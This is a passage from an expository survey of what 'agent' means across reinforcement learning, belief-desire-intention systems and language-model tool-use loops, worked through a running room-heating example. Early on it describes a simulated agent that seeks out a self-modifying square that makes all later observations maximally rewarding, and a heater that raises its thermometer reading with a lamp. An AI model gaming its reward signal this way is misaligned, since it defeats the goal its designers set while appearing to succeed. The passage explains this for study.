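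The boundary can also be in different places for different purposes. One agent could choose the room's target temperature and a second could run the heater. The first agent's choice would then be part of the second's environment. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) treats a camera as part of the environment even though the designer chose the camera. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that value functions depend on where the boundary is.

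Nothing physical enforces the rule. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) simulated an agent searching a grid for a dispenser of reward. One square modified the agent so that everything it observed afterwards was maximally rewarding. Once that square was within its planning horizon of six steps, the agent stopped looking for the dispenser and went straight to the square. Similarly, a heating program that could switch on a lamp beside the thermometer might use the lamp to raise the reading instead of heating the room, and by the formal definition it would be performing well.

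Some papers don't follow the rule that the reward function is outside the agent. The 2023 definition by Abel and colleagues leaves its location open, and *Darwin Mobile Agent* allows it to be inside or outside.

### Whether every goal can be a reward

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives at each step. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* supports it with examples. A robot that receives −1 for every step in a maze learns to leave quickly, and a chess program can learn from +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The reward should express what the designer wants, not how to achieve it, because a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might take them and still lose the game.

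In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the hypothesis by treating a task as a set of acceptable policies. They asked whether some reward function makes all of those policies optimal and every other policy worse. They considered only Markov rewards, which depend on the latest step, not the whole history, and proved that no such reward function exists for some tasks. One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, where any direction is acceptable.

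Another of their examples can be applied to the heated room. Suppose the weather sometimes warms or cools the room, so that both states occur under every policy, and the task is to make the heater respond to the temperature, in either direction. The two acceptable policies are to heat only when the room is cold and to heat only when it is warm. If both are optimal, then heating and not heating must be equally good in a cold room, and equally good in a warm one. Always heating and never heating are then optimal too. So no Markov reward can make only the policies that use feedback optimal, even though the closed-loop definition of an agent requires feedback.

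The same paper gives an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists. Abel and colleagues ran it on batches of 200 random tasks, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some tasks had no suitable reward, and this was more common when the acceptable policies differed widely from one another. Because the tasks were random sets of policies, we can learn little from these results about the goals people actually have.

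Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what the hypothesis assumes. They take a goal to be a preference between probability distributions over histories, and prove that a Markov reward can represent it if and only if it satisfies five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- **Completeness:** of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
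- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step $t$ before both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$.

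The first four guarantee a utility $u$ for whole histories. A designer could then pay the agent the change in utility at each step, but calculating it might require a memory of everything that had happened. With the fifth axiom, the latest step is enough:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ added at the front. The discount can vary from step to step, so the theorem covers average reward and tasks that end, as well as ordinary discounting. Bowling and colleagues have formalized the theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

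They use the result to answer the 2021 counterexamples. The task of responding to the temperature violates the fifth axiom, because whether it is good to heat a warm room depends on what the agent does in a cold one. The usual remedy is to enlarge the state. If the state also records the heater's last setting in the other condition, the reward can depend on whether the two settings differ.

Goals with a budget are harder to express as rewards. Suppose that a building manager wants as many warm hours as possible, provided that expected fuel use is at most 10 units. Plan A gives 5 warm hours for 10 units and plan B gives 8 for 12, so A is better because B breaks the limit. Now suppose that each plan is followed only if a fair coin lands heads, and the heater stays off otherwise. The gamble on A gives an expected 2.5 hours for 5 units, and the gamble on B gives 4 hours for 6 units. Both are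 within the limit, so B's is better. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that such goals do not always fit their notion of "goals and purposes". But the manager's request is ordinary, which seems a better reason to doubt the axiom's generality than to reject the request. Subtracting reward for fuel use, as in the two-state room example, replaces the limit with a different goal that may or may not lead to the same policy.

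Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the reward hypothesis as one of three assumptions the field should re-examine. They are particularly concerned about completeness, since some people think that values such as happiness and justice cannot be compared. They recommend that researchers recognise what reward rules out and stay open to other ways of describing goals, but not that they abandon reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that the drives of living things resist reduction to a single number, and cites Miura's proof that several rewards together can express goals that a single reward cannot. Bowling and colleagues accept this result but note that these extra goals must violate at least one axiom.

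*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the words of a language and preferences to their meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. In the two-state room, adding 1 to every reward raises the value of always heating from 6 to 16 and that of never heating from 0 to 10, but always heating is still better by 6, so the two reward functions express the same goal.

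### The learner and the policy it produces

"Agent" can mean the program that learns or the behaviour it has learned. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, shows the difference. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves that estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what it has just experienced:

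$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to explore. In the two-state room with heating at 0.4, the estimate for heating approaches 6. The estimate for leaving the heater off for one day approaches 5.4, because the agent earns nothing that day and then $0.9 \times 6$. The trained policy is to heat in both states.

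Suppose an engineer now copies that policy into the heating controller and removes the algorithm. The result is a fixed rule, which fails Kagan and colleagues' condition just as version (a) does. If the cost then rises to 1.2, the rule continues to heat, at a value of −2. Leaving exploration aside, a learner still running with $\alpha = 0.1$ would lower its estimate for heating a warm room from 6 to 5.38 in eight days. On the ninth day it would turn the heater off for the first time, and it would then heat less and less often as the influence of its old estimates faded.

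*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) uses "agent" only for a running instance of the algorithm, with its particular parameters and randomness, and defines the policy separately. The history-based definition covers both. The learner's actions depend on the whole history, because past rewards have shaped its estimates, while a frozen policy's actions depend only on the current state. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* objects that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent, and warns against treating one algorithm, such as Q-learning, as that model.

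The difference also affects what a developer should disclose. A description written before release may remain accurate for a frozen policy but be out of date within weeks for a system that keeps learning. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes documents that record what a system optimizes and that developers revise as the system and its use change. One of its worked examples is Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3.

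### Agents that never stop learning

Much of the theory assumes that an agent stops learning once it finds a good enough policy. In continual reinforcement learning, by contrast, the best agents never stop adapting. Abel and colleagues (2023) define this formally in three steps.

The designer chooses a basis, which is a set of simple agents, such as the four fixed rules for the two-state room. A learning rule then selects one member of the basis after each history, so a learner switches between simple agents. An agent is a continual learner, relative to that basis, if it never settles permanently on one member in any possible history. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if all the best available agents are continual learners.

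A heating system whose fuel price keeps moving between 0.4 and 1.2 is such a problem if the agent can learn the price only from its rewards. Any learner that settles on "always heat" or "never heat" will be wrong after the next change. Abel and colleagues simulated a similar case with ten environments. At each step there was a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching between them, and the agent could not observe the switch directly. One version of Q-learning kept $\alpha$ at 0.1, and the other gradually reduced it to zero. Averaged over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more reward, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

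Whether an agent counts as a continual learner under this definition depends heavily on the choice of basis. If the controller can read the price and the basis includes the rule "heat when fuel is cheap", an agent can adopt that rule and never switch again, so it is not a continual learner, even though its heater behaves just as before. If the basis instead consists of constant heater settings, version (a) counts as a continual learner in changing weather because it never settles on one. Abel and colleagues prove that any agent can be described as searching through some basis. They argue that the choice isn't arbitrary in practice, because the designer has usually chosen something like a neural network of a certain size, and the basis is the set of policies that network can represent. This works for systems whose design is known, but it doesn't let an outside observer tell a learner from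 a complicated fixed rule.

### What reinforcement learners are tested on

Because the definition centres on reward, so do the tests. Return measures how good a policy is, but two learners can end with the same policy after very different amounts of trial and error. Regret measures what the learning cost. If $r^*$ is the best achievable average reward per step, then

$$\text{regret after } T \text{ steps} = T\,r^* - (R_1 + R_2 + \cdots + R_T)$$

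With heating at 0.4, a learner that leaves the heater off on 12 of its first 30 days earns a total reward of 10.8 instead of 18, so its regret is 7.2. Sample efficiency is about how many steps the learner needs before its policy is close to the best. This matters in a building, where a thousand one-day steps would take almost three years.

All of these results vary from run to run because the learner explores at random and the environment may be random too. Researchers therefore train the same algorithm many times with different random seeds (the numbers that start the random-number generator) and report an average with a measure of spread. In one of Aslanides' experiments, the agent failed to find the source of reward in the first 50 steps in all 50 runs, which differed only in their seeds. That is evidence about the algorithm, whereas a single failure could have been bad luck. If the policy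 is already frozen, researchers can instead run that policy many times.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* discusses whether regret and sample complexity still apply when learning has no end point. In the example of the heating system with a changing price, regret depends on what the learner is compared with. If the two prices are equally common, always heating earns an average reward of 0.2 a day, never heating earns 0, and a perfectly informed agent would earn 0.3. A learner that averages 0.25 has a regret of 0.05 a day compared with the perfectly informed agent and −0.05 compared with always heating, the best fixed policy, so the tester has to decide which comparison is fair.

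### A single score over every environment

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took this kind of testing to its limit. Their universal intelligence measure scores an agent $\pi$ on its performance in every computable environment at once:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The set $E$ contains every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward stays between 0 and 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates $\mu$, so the factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight, and each additional bit halves that weight. An agent scores well by earning reward in many environments, especially simple ones, whatever its internal design.

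No one can calculate this score. To know $K(\mu)$, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce the right output. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Any practical test therefore has to estimate complexity and use only a sample of environments.

The score also depends on the reference machine, meaning the programming language in which the tester measures length. Changing the language alters every $K(\mu)$ by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a few bits are enough to change a ranking. Take only the two-state room with cheap fuel and the same room with expensive fuel, and rescale values so that −10 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1. Always heating then scores 0.8 with cheap fuel and 0.4 with expensive fuel, and never heating scores 0.5 with both. Suppose that one language describes the cheap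 room in 3 bits and the expensive room in 5, and that another does the reverse:

| | Cheap room simpler | Expensive room simpler |
|---|---|---|
| Always heat | 0.113 | 0.075 |
| Never heat | 0.078 | 0.078 |

The agents are the same in both columns, but the more "intelligent" one depends on the language.

The agent that maximizes this kind of weighted sum is called AIXI, and it is uncomputable. Aslanides describes it as a model of a maximally intelligent agent, but cites proofs that it explores too little to be optimal in the long run and that it can perform poorly with certain priors. AIXI's prior is the set of weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the choice of reference machine can affect both how well the agent performs and how a tester scores it.

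## An agent as a system with beliefs, desires and intentions

Researchers on belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems start from how an agent works inside and how long it takes to decide, both of which the universal intelligence measure ignores. A BDI agent chooses its actions by reasoning over its stored beliefs, desires and intentions. A "belief" here is an entry in the program's record of its surroundings, and it may be wrong. The design comes from a philosopher's account of how people with limited time make plans and keep to them.

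### Why an intention is more than a strong desire

Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is a separate state with its own role in reasoning, rather than a combination of beliefs and desires, as most philosophical theories had treated it. Someone may want both to take the train on Friday and to drive, even though she can make only one trip. Deciding on the train has effects that wanting it more would not have. She stops reconsidering the choice, rules out conflicting plans such as giving a colleague a lift, and has to work out how to get to the station.

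Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, turned this into an argument about software. Their example is a system that decides the order in which aircraft land. It needs stored beliefs because no single reading gives the wind everywhere, and it needs desires to represent the landing times and priorities it should aim for. Classical decision theory would have it recalculate the best plan after every change, but the wind may change again during the calculation, and the time might be better spent acting. An ordinary program would run its plan to the end, even if the plan had stopped making sense. Storing the chosen plan as an intention lets the system keep to the plan and reconsider only after significant changes.

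Their own system, OASIS, was then being tested at Sydney airport, with up to seventy or eighty agents running at once. One agent computed a landing order and kept to it until all the aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. A change in the wind alone did not make it recompute the order.

### Intention in logic

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, defined intention by the conditions under which an agent may give up a goal. Their basic notion is the persistent goal:

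$$\text{P-GOAL}(p) = \text{GOAL}(\Diamond p) \wedge \text{BEL}(\neg p) \wedge \text{BEFORE}\bigl(\text{BEL}(p) \vee \text{BEL}(\Box \neg p),\ \neg\text{GOAL}(\Diamond p)\bigr)$$

Here $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $\Box$ means "always". The agent has the goal that $p$ will become true and believes that it is not true yet. It cannot drop the goal until it believes that $p$ is true or that $p$ never will be. The goal is the "choice" of the paper's title and its persistence is the "commitment". An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of doing that action while believing, immediately beforehand, that it is about to do so. The belief condition excludes accidents, such as a heater coming on because of a wiring fault.

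*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats intention as being as basic as belief and desire, rather than defining it in terms of them. In its logic, each possible world is a tree of futures that branches wherever the agent has a choice. One set of worlds represents what the agent believes possible, a second its goals (desires that are consistent with one another and that it believes achievable) and a third its intentions. The agent believes whatever is true in every world of the first set, and its goals and intentions are defined in the same way from the second and third. Each belief world must have a corresponding goal world that keeps only some of its branches, and each goal world must have a corresponding intention world that keeps only some of the goal world's branches.

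The sets may also contain other worlds, which solves a problem about side effects. Someone who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this always hurts shouldn't have to intend the pain. In Rao and Georgeff's logic she doesn't have to, because her intention worlds can include one where the filling is painless, even though she believes no such world is possible. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, all goal worlds must be belief worlds, so an agent has as a goal everything it believes is inevitable, including that the sun will rise.

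Both logics describe ideal agents. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent believes every logical truth, which no program could do. They acknowledge this as a standard defect of possible-worlds theories.

### One cancelled meeting

Rao and Georgeff used their logic to define three kinds of commitment. Let $\phi$ be "the room is at 20 °C", and let $I$ be the intention that $\phi$ will inevitably come true. With $\mathsf{U}$ for "until", the rules are:

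$$\text{Blind:}\quad I \to \text{inevitable}\,\bigl(I \ \mathsf{U}\ \text{BEL}(\phi)\bigr)$$

$$\text{Single-minded:}\quad I \to \text{inevitable}\,\bigl(I \ \mathsf{U}\ (\text{BEL}(\phi) \vee \neg\text{BEL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond\phi))\bigr)$$

$$\text{Open-minded:}\quad I \to \text{inevitable}\,\bigl(I \ \mathsf{U}\ (\text{BEL}(\phi) \vee \neg\text{GOAL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond\phi))\bigr)$$

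"Inevitable" means true on every branch of the future, and "optional" means true on at least one. A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent drops it if it no longer has the goal.

Suppose version (c) of the heating system, the BDI program, measures a room temperature of 17 °C at four in the morning and intends to warm the room for a meeting at nine. At full power, the heating will bring the room to 20 °C at about 8:42. At six o'clock, when the room is at about 18.5 °C, someone cancels the meeting.

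| Commitment | If the meeting is cancelled at six | If the heater breaks for good at six |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | heats until 8:42 | never gives up |
| Single-minded | heats until 8:42 | gives up |
| Open-minded | stops at six | gives up |

The single-minded program wastes more than half of the plan's heating, because a warm room is still possible when nobody needs one. If the programmer had written the intention as "the nine o'clock meeting takes place in a warm room", the cancellation would have made that intention impossible, and the single-minded program would have stopped too. So the wording of an intention can matter as much as the type of commitment. The open-minded program stops in both cases because the logic allows an agent to have only goals that it believes are achievable.

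Rao and Georgeff add a rule that an agent does not keep an intention forever, and prove that a blindly committed agent must then eventually believe that it has succeeded. If the heater is broken and the room stays cold, the agent must come to believe, falsely, that the room is warm. Their 1995 paper describes a blindly committed agent as one that denies any change to its beliefs that would conflict with its commitments.

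### The interpreter loop

A theorem prover that worked directly from these axioms could take unlimited time to choose an action. Rao and Georgeff therefore designed a simpler program that repeats seven steps:

1. An option generator reads a queue of recent events and lists possible responses. At four o'clock, the events include a reminder of the meeting, and one option is to heat the room at full power.
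2. A deliberation procedure selects some of the options.
3. The program adds them to its intentions.
4. If an intention calls for an action now, the program carries it out by, for example, turning the heater up.
5. New events from outside, such as a temperature reading, join the queue.
6. The program drops desires and intentions that it has achieved.
7. It drops those that have become impossible.

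Steps 6 and 7 amount to single-minded commitment. To stop heating when someone cancels the meeting, version (c) also needs a plan that responds to the cancellation by removing the goal.

Even this loop was too slow in its ideal form, so Rao and Georgeff simplified the data. Their practical systems store only simple facts about the present as beliefs, and they choose from a library of plans that people have written in advance. Each plan lists the event that triggers it, the conditions under which it applies and the steps to take. In GWENDOLEN, a later BDI programming language, the heating plan might look like this:

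```
+!warm : { B meeting(nine), ~B at_target } <- heat(full);
```

When the program acquires the goal `warm`, it turns the heater to full power if it believes there is a meeting at nine and does not believe that the room has reached its target.

Programmers can add plans for special cases to a belief-desire-intention agent without rewriting its existing plans. Rao and Georgeff report that replacing FORTRAN rules with plans in an air-combat simulation cut the time needed to change a tactic from two months to less than a day. They were describing a system they designed, and some of the gain may have come from moving to a higher-level language.

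### Bold and cautious agents

Rao and Georgeff's logic leaves open how often an agent should check whether its intentions still make sense. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in a simplified Tileworld, a simulated grid with obstacles where holes appear and disappear at random. The agent scored points by reaching a hole before it vanished, and its effectiveness was its score as a fraction of the points available. Bold agents completed their current plan before considering another, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how much time planning took.

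Bold agents did better than cautious ones when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. Bold agents did worse when it changed quickly, because they kept walking towards holes that had disappeared. Agents also did better if they responded to particular events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for, than if they ignored everything until they finished a plan.

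A short calculation gives the same trade-off for the heating program. Suppose that it checks the calendar every $k$ hours while heating, and that each check costs $c$. Cancellations occur at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and each hour of unnecessary heating costs $w$. A cancellation falls, on average, halfway between two checks and so wastes $k/2$ hours. The total cost per hour is

$$\frac{c}{k} + \frac{\lambda w k}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest when} \quad k = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda w}}.$$

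If a check is as wasteful as six minutes of unneeded heating and cancellations come once every 20 hours, the program should check every two hours. If they come once every five hours, it should check every hour. In practice, looking at a calendar takes almost no work, so a heating program can be very cautious. Boldness makes more sense for a system like OASIS, whose plans take much more work to recompute.

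### Weak and strong agency

Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency requires four properties, none of which depends on internal records of belief. Autonomy has its usual sense, but also requires the system to have some control over its own actions. Social ability means it communicates with other agents or with people. Reactivity means it responds in time to changes in its environment, and proactiveness means it takes the initiative in pursuing goals. Version (a), the fixed controller, is autonomous and reactive, but it exchanges no messages and would not start heating at four for a meeting at nine.

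Their strong notion also requires that the designers conceive of or build the system using concepts normally applied to people, such as belief, intention and obligation. Version (c) qualifies because it stores these explicitly. Version (b), the reinforcement learner, might learn to heat the room before meetings, but it could do so using only a table of numbers.

Yoav Shoham made the strong notion a way of writing software, which he called agent-oriented programming. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) dates his proposal to 1991 and describes it as promoting a social view of computing. In agent-oriented programming, agents inform one another of facts and ask one another to act. Shoham's language AGENT0 gives each agent a set of capabilities, some initial beliefs and rules for making commitments. For instance, a calendar program might ask the heating program for a warm room at nine,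 and a rule could make the heating program accept if it believed it had no conflicting commitment. This commitment is to another agent, whereas a BDI intention need not involve anyone else. Shoham also held that a component becomes an agent when a programmer chooses to treat it in mental terms, so even a light switch could count.

### Proving what a program will decide

When beliefs and intentions are separate data, engineers can prove things about them. Model checking is an automatic method that explores every possible run of a system with finitely many states and tests whether a logical formula holds in all of them. The usual safety property is that nothing bad ever happens, or $\Box\,\neg\text{bad}$. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, replaced it with a property of the agent's beliefs:

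$$\Box\,\mathbf{B}_{\text{agent}}\,\neg\text{bad}$$

The aim was to show that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes is unsafe. This avoids the need to model the physical world in detail, because the checker can supply every possible combination of incoming information and examine what the program does with it.

One of their examples is a simulated robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble. Whenever the robot's program, written in GWENDOLEN, requested sensor data, the checker tried both possibilities, that the robot could see a person and that it could not. The checker ran the program itself, not a simplified model of it. It proved that if the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty, and that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited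 all nine squares.

Neither result guarantees that the robot finds the person. To prove that it does, Dennis and colleagues also assumed that the sensors are accurate, the motors work and the person stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time. The result was similar for a second robot, which lifted rubble until its sensors indicated that the area was clear. The checker showed that this robot would form the intention to free the person, but could not show that it would ever believe the person was free.

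An engineer could prove in the same way that version (c) never turns the heater off while it believes that the pipes are close to freezing. But if the thermometer sticks at 8 °C on a frosty night, the program may turn the heater off and a pipe may burst, even though the proof is still valid. The proof would also miss any danger that the property leaves out, such as a gas leak. Dennis and colleagues state that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not their external effects, and they recommend analysing the physical control system separately. A Lyapunov certificate could be part of that analysis.

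Engineers still choose BDI agents because a model checker can examine the code that will run on site. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends them partly for this reason. The checking happens before the code runs, so it does not slow the system down.

### The dispute over "agentic AI"

Botti objects that people now use "agentic AI" as if it named a discovery, when it describes what researchers have called intelligent agents since the 1990s. For example, IBM describes an agentic home energy system that coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances, which Botti says is an ordinary multi-agent system. Botti fears that newcomers will overlook decades of work on coordination, communication standards and trust, and repeat old mistakes. The textbook on agentic language models by van Duijn and colleagues gives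 this worry some support, since it has only a short subsection on BDI. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, agree that the new terms are buzzwords.

The objection is convincing for the weak notion of agency, because Botti's criteria are the same four properties and many language-model agents have them. That doesn't make these systems agents in the strong sense. *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) matches beliefs to memory, desires to goals and constraints, and intentions to adopted plans and tool calls. But a language model's written plan is not yet a commitment, because the model may write a different one at the next step unless other software makes it follow the first.

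BDI programs and language models also handle beliefs differently. When someone cancels the meeting, a BDI program deletes an entry, and the change applies to every later decision. Bădică and colleagues point out that stating a fact in a language model's prompt affects only the current session and doesn't change the model's stored knowledge. The surrounding software can save the fact and supply it again, but whether the model uses it is still probabilistic.

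Botti concedes that a language model which can interpret an arbitrary instruction and break it into steps is a leap beyond a BDI agent that "only knows a fixed library of plans". If the organiser writes "let's do Thursday instead, and could it be less stuffy than last time?", version (c) can respond only if a programmer foresaw such a message, while version (d), built around a language model, can probably work out what to do. Alenezi describes a choice between designs that engineers can verify and designs that adapt, and finds that production systems increasingly combine the two.

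Some of these hybrids keep the BDI program in control. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) describes ChatBDI as using a language model as an interface between people and BDI agents. *Controlled Yet Natural* tested a similar division of labour in a 2025 training system for child helpline volunteers, in which BDI rules govern the simulated child's side of the conversation and a language model adds flexibility. It concludes that the model should work with the rules and not replace them, partly because language models introduce biases. NatBDI goes further by storing beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences and using a language model to check whether the beliefs satisfy a plan's conditions.

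How much of a safety proof remains valid depends on what the language model is allowed to change. If it only turns messages into beliefs, the proof about the heater and the pipes still holds, and a misread message has the same effect as a faulty thermometer. If it can add new plans while the system runs, the proof no longer applies, because the checker never examined those plans.

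## An agent as a language model that directs its own tool use

In version (d) of the heating system, a language model generates each step as it goes, instead of a programmer writing the plans in advance. The harness carries out each step.

### The tool-use loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it can't read a thermometer or turn on a heater. The harness gives it a list of tools, with a name for each one, a description in English and the inputs it accepts. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a set format, such as `set_heater(2)`. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the history, which the model reads before its next step:

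```
history = instructions + goal
repeat at most N times:
    output = model(history)
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output
    result = harness.execute(output.tool_call)
    history = history + output + result
stop: limit reached
```

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent's operation as a while loop that runs until it meets an exit condition, such as a reply with no tool call, an error or a maximum number of turns.

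Suppose that the harness starts version (d) at four in the morning with a limit of 20 turns, and that one of its tools pauses the run until a given time. The run might go like this:

| Time | Tool call | Result added to the history |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00 | `read_calendar(today)` | one meeting in the room, at nine |
| 4:00 | `read_temperature()` | 17 °C |
| 4:00 | `get_forecast()` | 5 °C outside all morning |
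| 4:00 | `set_heater(2)` | heater at full power |
| 4:00 | `wait_until(6:00)` | it is now 6:00 |
| 6:00 | `read_calendar(today)` | the nine o'clock meeting is cancelled |
| 6:00 | `set_heater(0)` | heater off |

On its eighth turn the model writes a short report with no tool call, and the run ends. The open-minded BDI program also stopped heating at six, because its programmer had provided for cancellations. In this run, the heater turns off only because the model decided to check the calendar again. If the model had waited until nine, it would have heated an empty room all morning. A harness that starts a new run whenever someone edits the calendar would remove that risk.

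The model stores nothing between turns, so the harness sends it the whole history each time. Willison describes this history as the agent's short-term memory, and suggests adding long-term memory as an extra set of tools. The reason for doing so is partly cost. Language models read text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. If the instructions take up $L$ tokens and each step adds $s$ more, then $n$ turns require the model to read

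$$nL + \frac{s\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With $L = 1000$ and $s = 200$, the eight turns above come to 13,600 tokens. A single run of 48 turns a day would reach 11.6 million in a week, while a fresh run each day would need only 1.9 million. But a fresh run starts with no record of the day before, unless the model has used a tool to save some notes.

The pattern comes from *ReAct* (2022), in which Shunyu Yao and colleagues prompted a language model to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as searching Wikipedia. Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025) still use it in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* to illustrate how a model combines reasoning with tools. In *ReAct*, a few worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to write its actions, whereas model providers now build tool calls into their programming interfaces. Many tools also connect through the Model Context Protocol,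 an open standard from the AI company Anthropic. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that 20 of 30 prominent agent products supported it. Willison left "set by a user" out of his definition because one model can now set the goal for another.

### Where developers draw the line

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* divides "agentic systems" into two kinds. In a workflow, code written in advance determines the order in which models and tools run. In an agent, the model directs its own process and use of tools. The heating job could be a workflow: at four each morning, a script fetches the calendar, asks the model whether any entry is a meeting in the room, and turns on the heater if the answer is yes. The model's judgement affects whether the room is heated, but the model can't decide to check the calendar again at six.

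OpenAI's guide defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". It adds that the language model must control how the work proceeds, which rules out simple chatbots and programs that only classify text. An agent should also recognise when it has finished, correct its actions, and hand control back to the user if it fails.

LangChain, which makes tools for building these systems, defines an agent in *What is an agent?* as any system in which a language model decides the control flow, meaning the order in which a program's steps run. Willison's definition, tools in a loop to achieve a goal, is narrower because it requires repetition. He takes "to achieve a goal" to mean that the loop has a stopping condition.

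All four definitions include version (d), but they differ on whether a simpler system counts as an agent. Suppose a model reads each email sent to a building's heating desk and chooses one of two scripts to run. One changes a room's heating times, and the other reports a fault to the maintenance staff. The model makes only this choice, and ordinary code does the rest.

| | What makes a system an agent | The email router |
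|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | the model directs its own process and tool use | a workflow |
| OpenAI | the model manages the work and chooses tools | unclear |
| LangChain | the model decides the control flow | an agent, barely |
| Willison | the model runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal | not an agent |

Anthropic lists routing as a type of workflow. LangChain's post says that a router with two paths fits its definition of an agent but not most people's idea of one, and recommends asking how "agentic" a system is rather than whether it is an agent. OpenAI's guide could support either classification. One of its examples is a "triage agent" whose only job is to pass a customer's question to one of three other agents, and the guide counts this handoff as a kind of tool. But the guide also says that agents can tell whether a job is finished and correct a wrong choice, which the email router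 can't do.

Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents also has a borderline case. In one of the workflows it lists, a central model breaks a task into parts that nobody specified in advance and gives them to other models. Code fixes the overall pattern, but the model decides the steps.

In a later LangChain post, *What is an AI agent?*, Ou (2026) separates three decisions: what each step produces, which step comes next and which steps are available. The email router makes the second decision once, and version (d) makes it on every turn. Neither makes the third, because people wrote all the tools. Ou gives Voyager as an example of a system that makes the third decision, since it learned skills in the game Minecraft and reused them later.

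OpenAI has also published looser definitions. Willison (2025) quotes one from an October 2025 press pack, in which an agent is "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user". The fixed controller in version (a) fits this definition but not Willison's own, because the controller contains no language model.

The distinction between workflows and agents matters most when a team chooses what to build. Anthropic recommends the simplest design that works, because agents cost more and their errors can compound. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a mistake that ruined the task, a run of 50 steps would succeed only about 60% of the time. Real agents can do better because each tool result gives the model a chance to detect and correct an error. Ou also warns against choosing too simple a design, because a fixed path fails on inputs its programmers did not expect.

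### Executing a policy and generating one

Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that the agents these definitions describe are more than an old idea with a new component. In an operating system, a process is a running program with its own memory and limits on what it may use. Foster's thesis is that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal".

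Foster lists four properties of agents: they persist over time, act without waiting for a request, pursue goals, and work in open environments that nobody has fully described to them. Each property is found in some older systems, and some have several. For Foster, the difference is whether a system executes a policy, following a rule that people settled before it started, or generates one by working out a course of action after it receives the goal.

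Three examples show what Foster excludes. All three can have a great deal of autonomy, but none of them writes a new plan. A Kubernetes operator is a controller within Kubernetes, which is software that manages programs across many computers. It compares the actual state with the desired state and applies a known correction, much as a thermostat does. An automated trading system may earn money all day without supervision, but it follows strategies that analysts have written. An adaptive controller changes its own parameters, such as the gain in version (a), but the structure of its formula stays the same.

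Foster treats this as a continuum from fixed procedures, through policies with adjustable parameters and then planners, to open-ended policy generators. Version (a) is near the beginning and version (d) is at the end. Version (c), the BDI program, is somewhere in between because it selects and combines plans that people have written.

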